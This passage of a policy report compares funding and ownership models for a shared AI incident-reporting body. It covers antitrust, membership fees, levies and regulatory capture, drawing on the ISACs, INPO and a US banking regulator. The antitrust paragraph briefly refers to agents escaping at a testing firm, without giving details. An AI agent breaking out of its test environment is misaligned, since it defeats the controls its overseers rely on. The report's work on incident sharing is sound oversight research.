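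| Frontier Model Forum | Six large American companies | Its members | Members, for safety and security only | Nothing, because the agreement is voluntary |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (draft) | Open to developers, users, researchers and governments | Undecided | The exchange and affected parties, with the lessons made public | Membership rules |
| US coordination group | Unnamed AI developers and essential services | No funding announced | The participants | No duty announced |
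| H.R. 9333 (draft) | Anyone who chooses to report | NIST, with no new money in the draft | NIST or a research body it chooses, with publication rules to follow | Nothing |
| CSET's scheme (proposal) | Organisations that the law covers, volunteers and the public | Unspecified | An independent outside body and the investigators | The law, for specified incidents |

No effort yet combines secure funding, a legal duty to report and participation by the leading developers. The leading developers take part in the forum, but it places them under no legal duty to report. SAFE would set deadlines, but these would not bind the two companies with the worst recent record.

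The five forms of ownership also differ in what could go wrong. These ratings are rough judgements:

| Risk | Agency | Consortium | Contractor | Intergovernmental body | Federation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture by the companies it covers | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Exclusion of newcomers | Low | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Trouble with antitrust law | Low | High | Low | Low | Medium |
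| Sudden budget cuts | High | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| Political control | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Foreign developers refuse to report | High | Medium | High | Low, if their governments join | Low |

A consortium and an agency have nearly opposite weaknesses, which is one reason INPO works better with a regulator behind it than it would alone. The low ratings for a federation assume that its parts have separate funding and actually exchange cases. Five centres that depended on one government grant would be as vulnerable as a single agency.

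Companies often cite antitrust law as a reason not to share information. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to break the law, and telling a rival how an agent escaped should be similarly safe. Agreeing with rivals to delay new models, or to stop hiring a particular testing firm, would be far riskier. After the breakouts at Irregular, four developers could lawfully have shared information about the faulty set-up, but a joint decision to boycott the firm might have led to an antitrust case.

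Antitrust law can also protect newcomers. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit to proceed from Radiant Burners, a small company whose gas heater had failed to get the American Gas Association's seal of approval. The company said the association's tests were unfair and that the association's members, who included makers of competing heaters, refused to supply gas to customers who used the heater. An AI consortium whose approval mattered to customers or insurers would need published criteria and an appeal to someone outside the industry.

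### Taxes, levies and membership fees

The ISACs have tried all three ways of paying. Banks pay their centre a membership fee based on their size. The electricity centre is funded by a levy that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the industry's standards body, charges companies in proportion to the power they deliver. The corporation also enforces reliability rules, so it keeps the centre's staff separate from its enforcement staff. The centre for state and local governments relied heavily on federal money until CISA cut about $10 million in March 2025 and ended its support that September. The centre then began charging its members.

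*Why host your Foundation at The Linux Foundation?* (Dolan, 2023) lists membership, grants and donations as the usual income of the foundation's projects, so SAFE would probably depend on them too. Membership fees suit a service that only members can use, but they work less well when a body gives its most useful product away.

Suppose a shared body costs $60 million a year, split equally among six developers that each gain $15 million from it. Each pays $10 million and nets $5 million. If the body publishes its warnings, though, a developer that leaves might still gain $12 million without paying, which is $7 million more than it nets as a member. The other five have the same incentive to leave. A body funded by membership fees therefore has a reason to keep its warnings secret, even when publishing them would do more good.

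Funding the body from general taxes avoids this, and it makes sense because hospitals, schools and the public also benefit from the warnings. But a legislature can end the funding at any time, and an agency can let a contract lapse, as nearly happened to the CVE list.

A compulsory levy on developers prevents free-riding without an annual fight over public money, provided that the law lets the shared body spend what it collects. A charge for each report would penalize developers for reporting incidents. A flat charge would be simple, but if 20 developers split a budget of $50 million, each would owe $2.5 million, which could ruin a firm of thirty people. If those developers had combined AI revenue of $100 billion, a levy of five cents on every $100 would raise the same amount and cost a small firm very little.

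A charge on revenue misses developers that give their models away, even when those models cause incidents. INPO divides its costs among companies according to how many reactors each owns, which came to slightly under $1 million a reactor in 2010. The closest equivalent for AI would be a charge on the computing power a developer uses to train its models. This would cover the large open-weight developers, but not the businesses that run their models.

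A levy can also make a supervisor too lenient with its largest payer. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US banking regulator, was funded by fees from the banks it supervised. Washington Mutual provided more than a tenth of the office's income in the years before the bank failed in 2008, and a Senate inquiry later found that the office had been far too lenient with it. Banks could also change regulators by changing their type of licence, which gave the office a reason to please them. Congress abolished the office after the crisis.

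The leading AI developers would probably each provide a much larger share of a levy than Washington Mutual did. The law should therefore fix the rate and prevent developers from choosing which body collects it. Taxes could pay for the public warnings, so that a single company's complaint would threaten less of the budget. A reserve equal to a year's spending would give the staff time to find other funding if either source ended.
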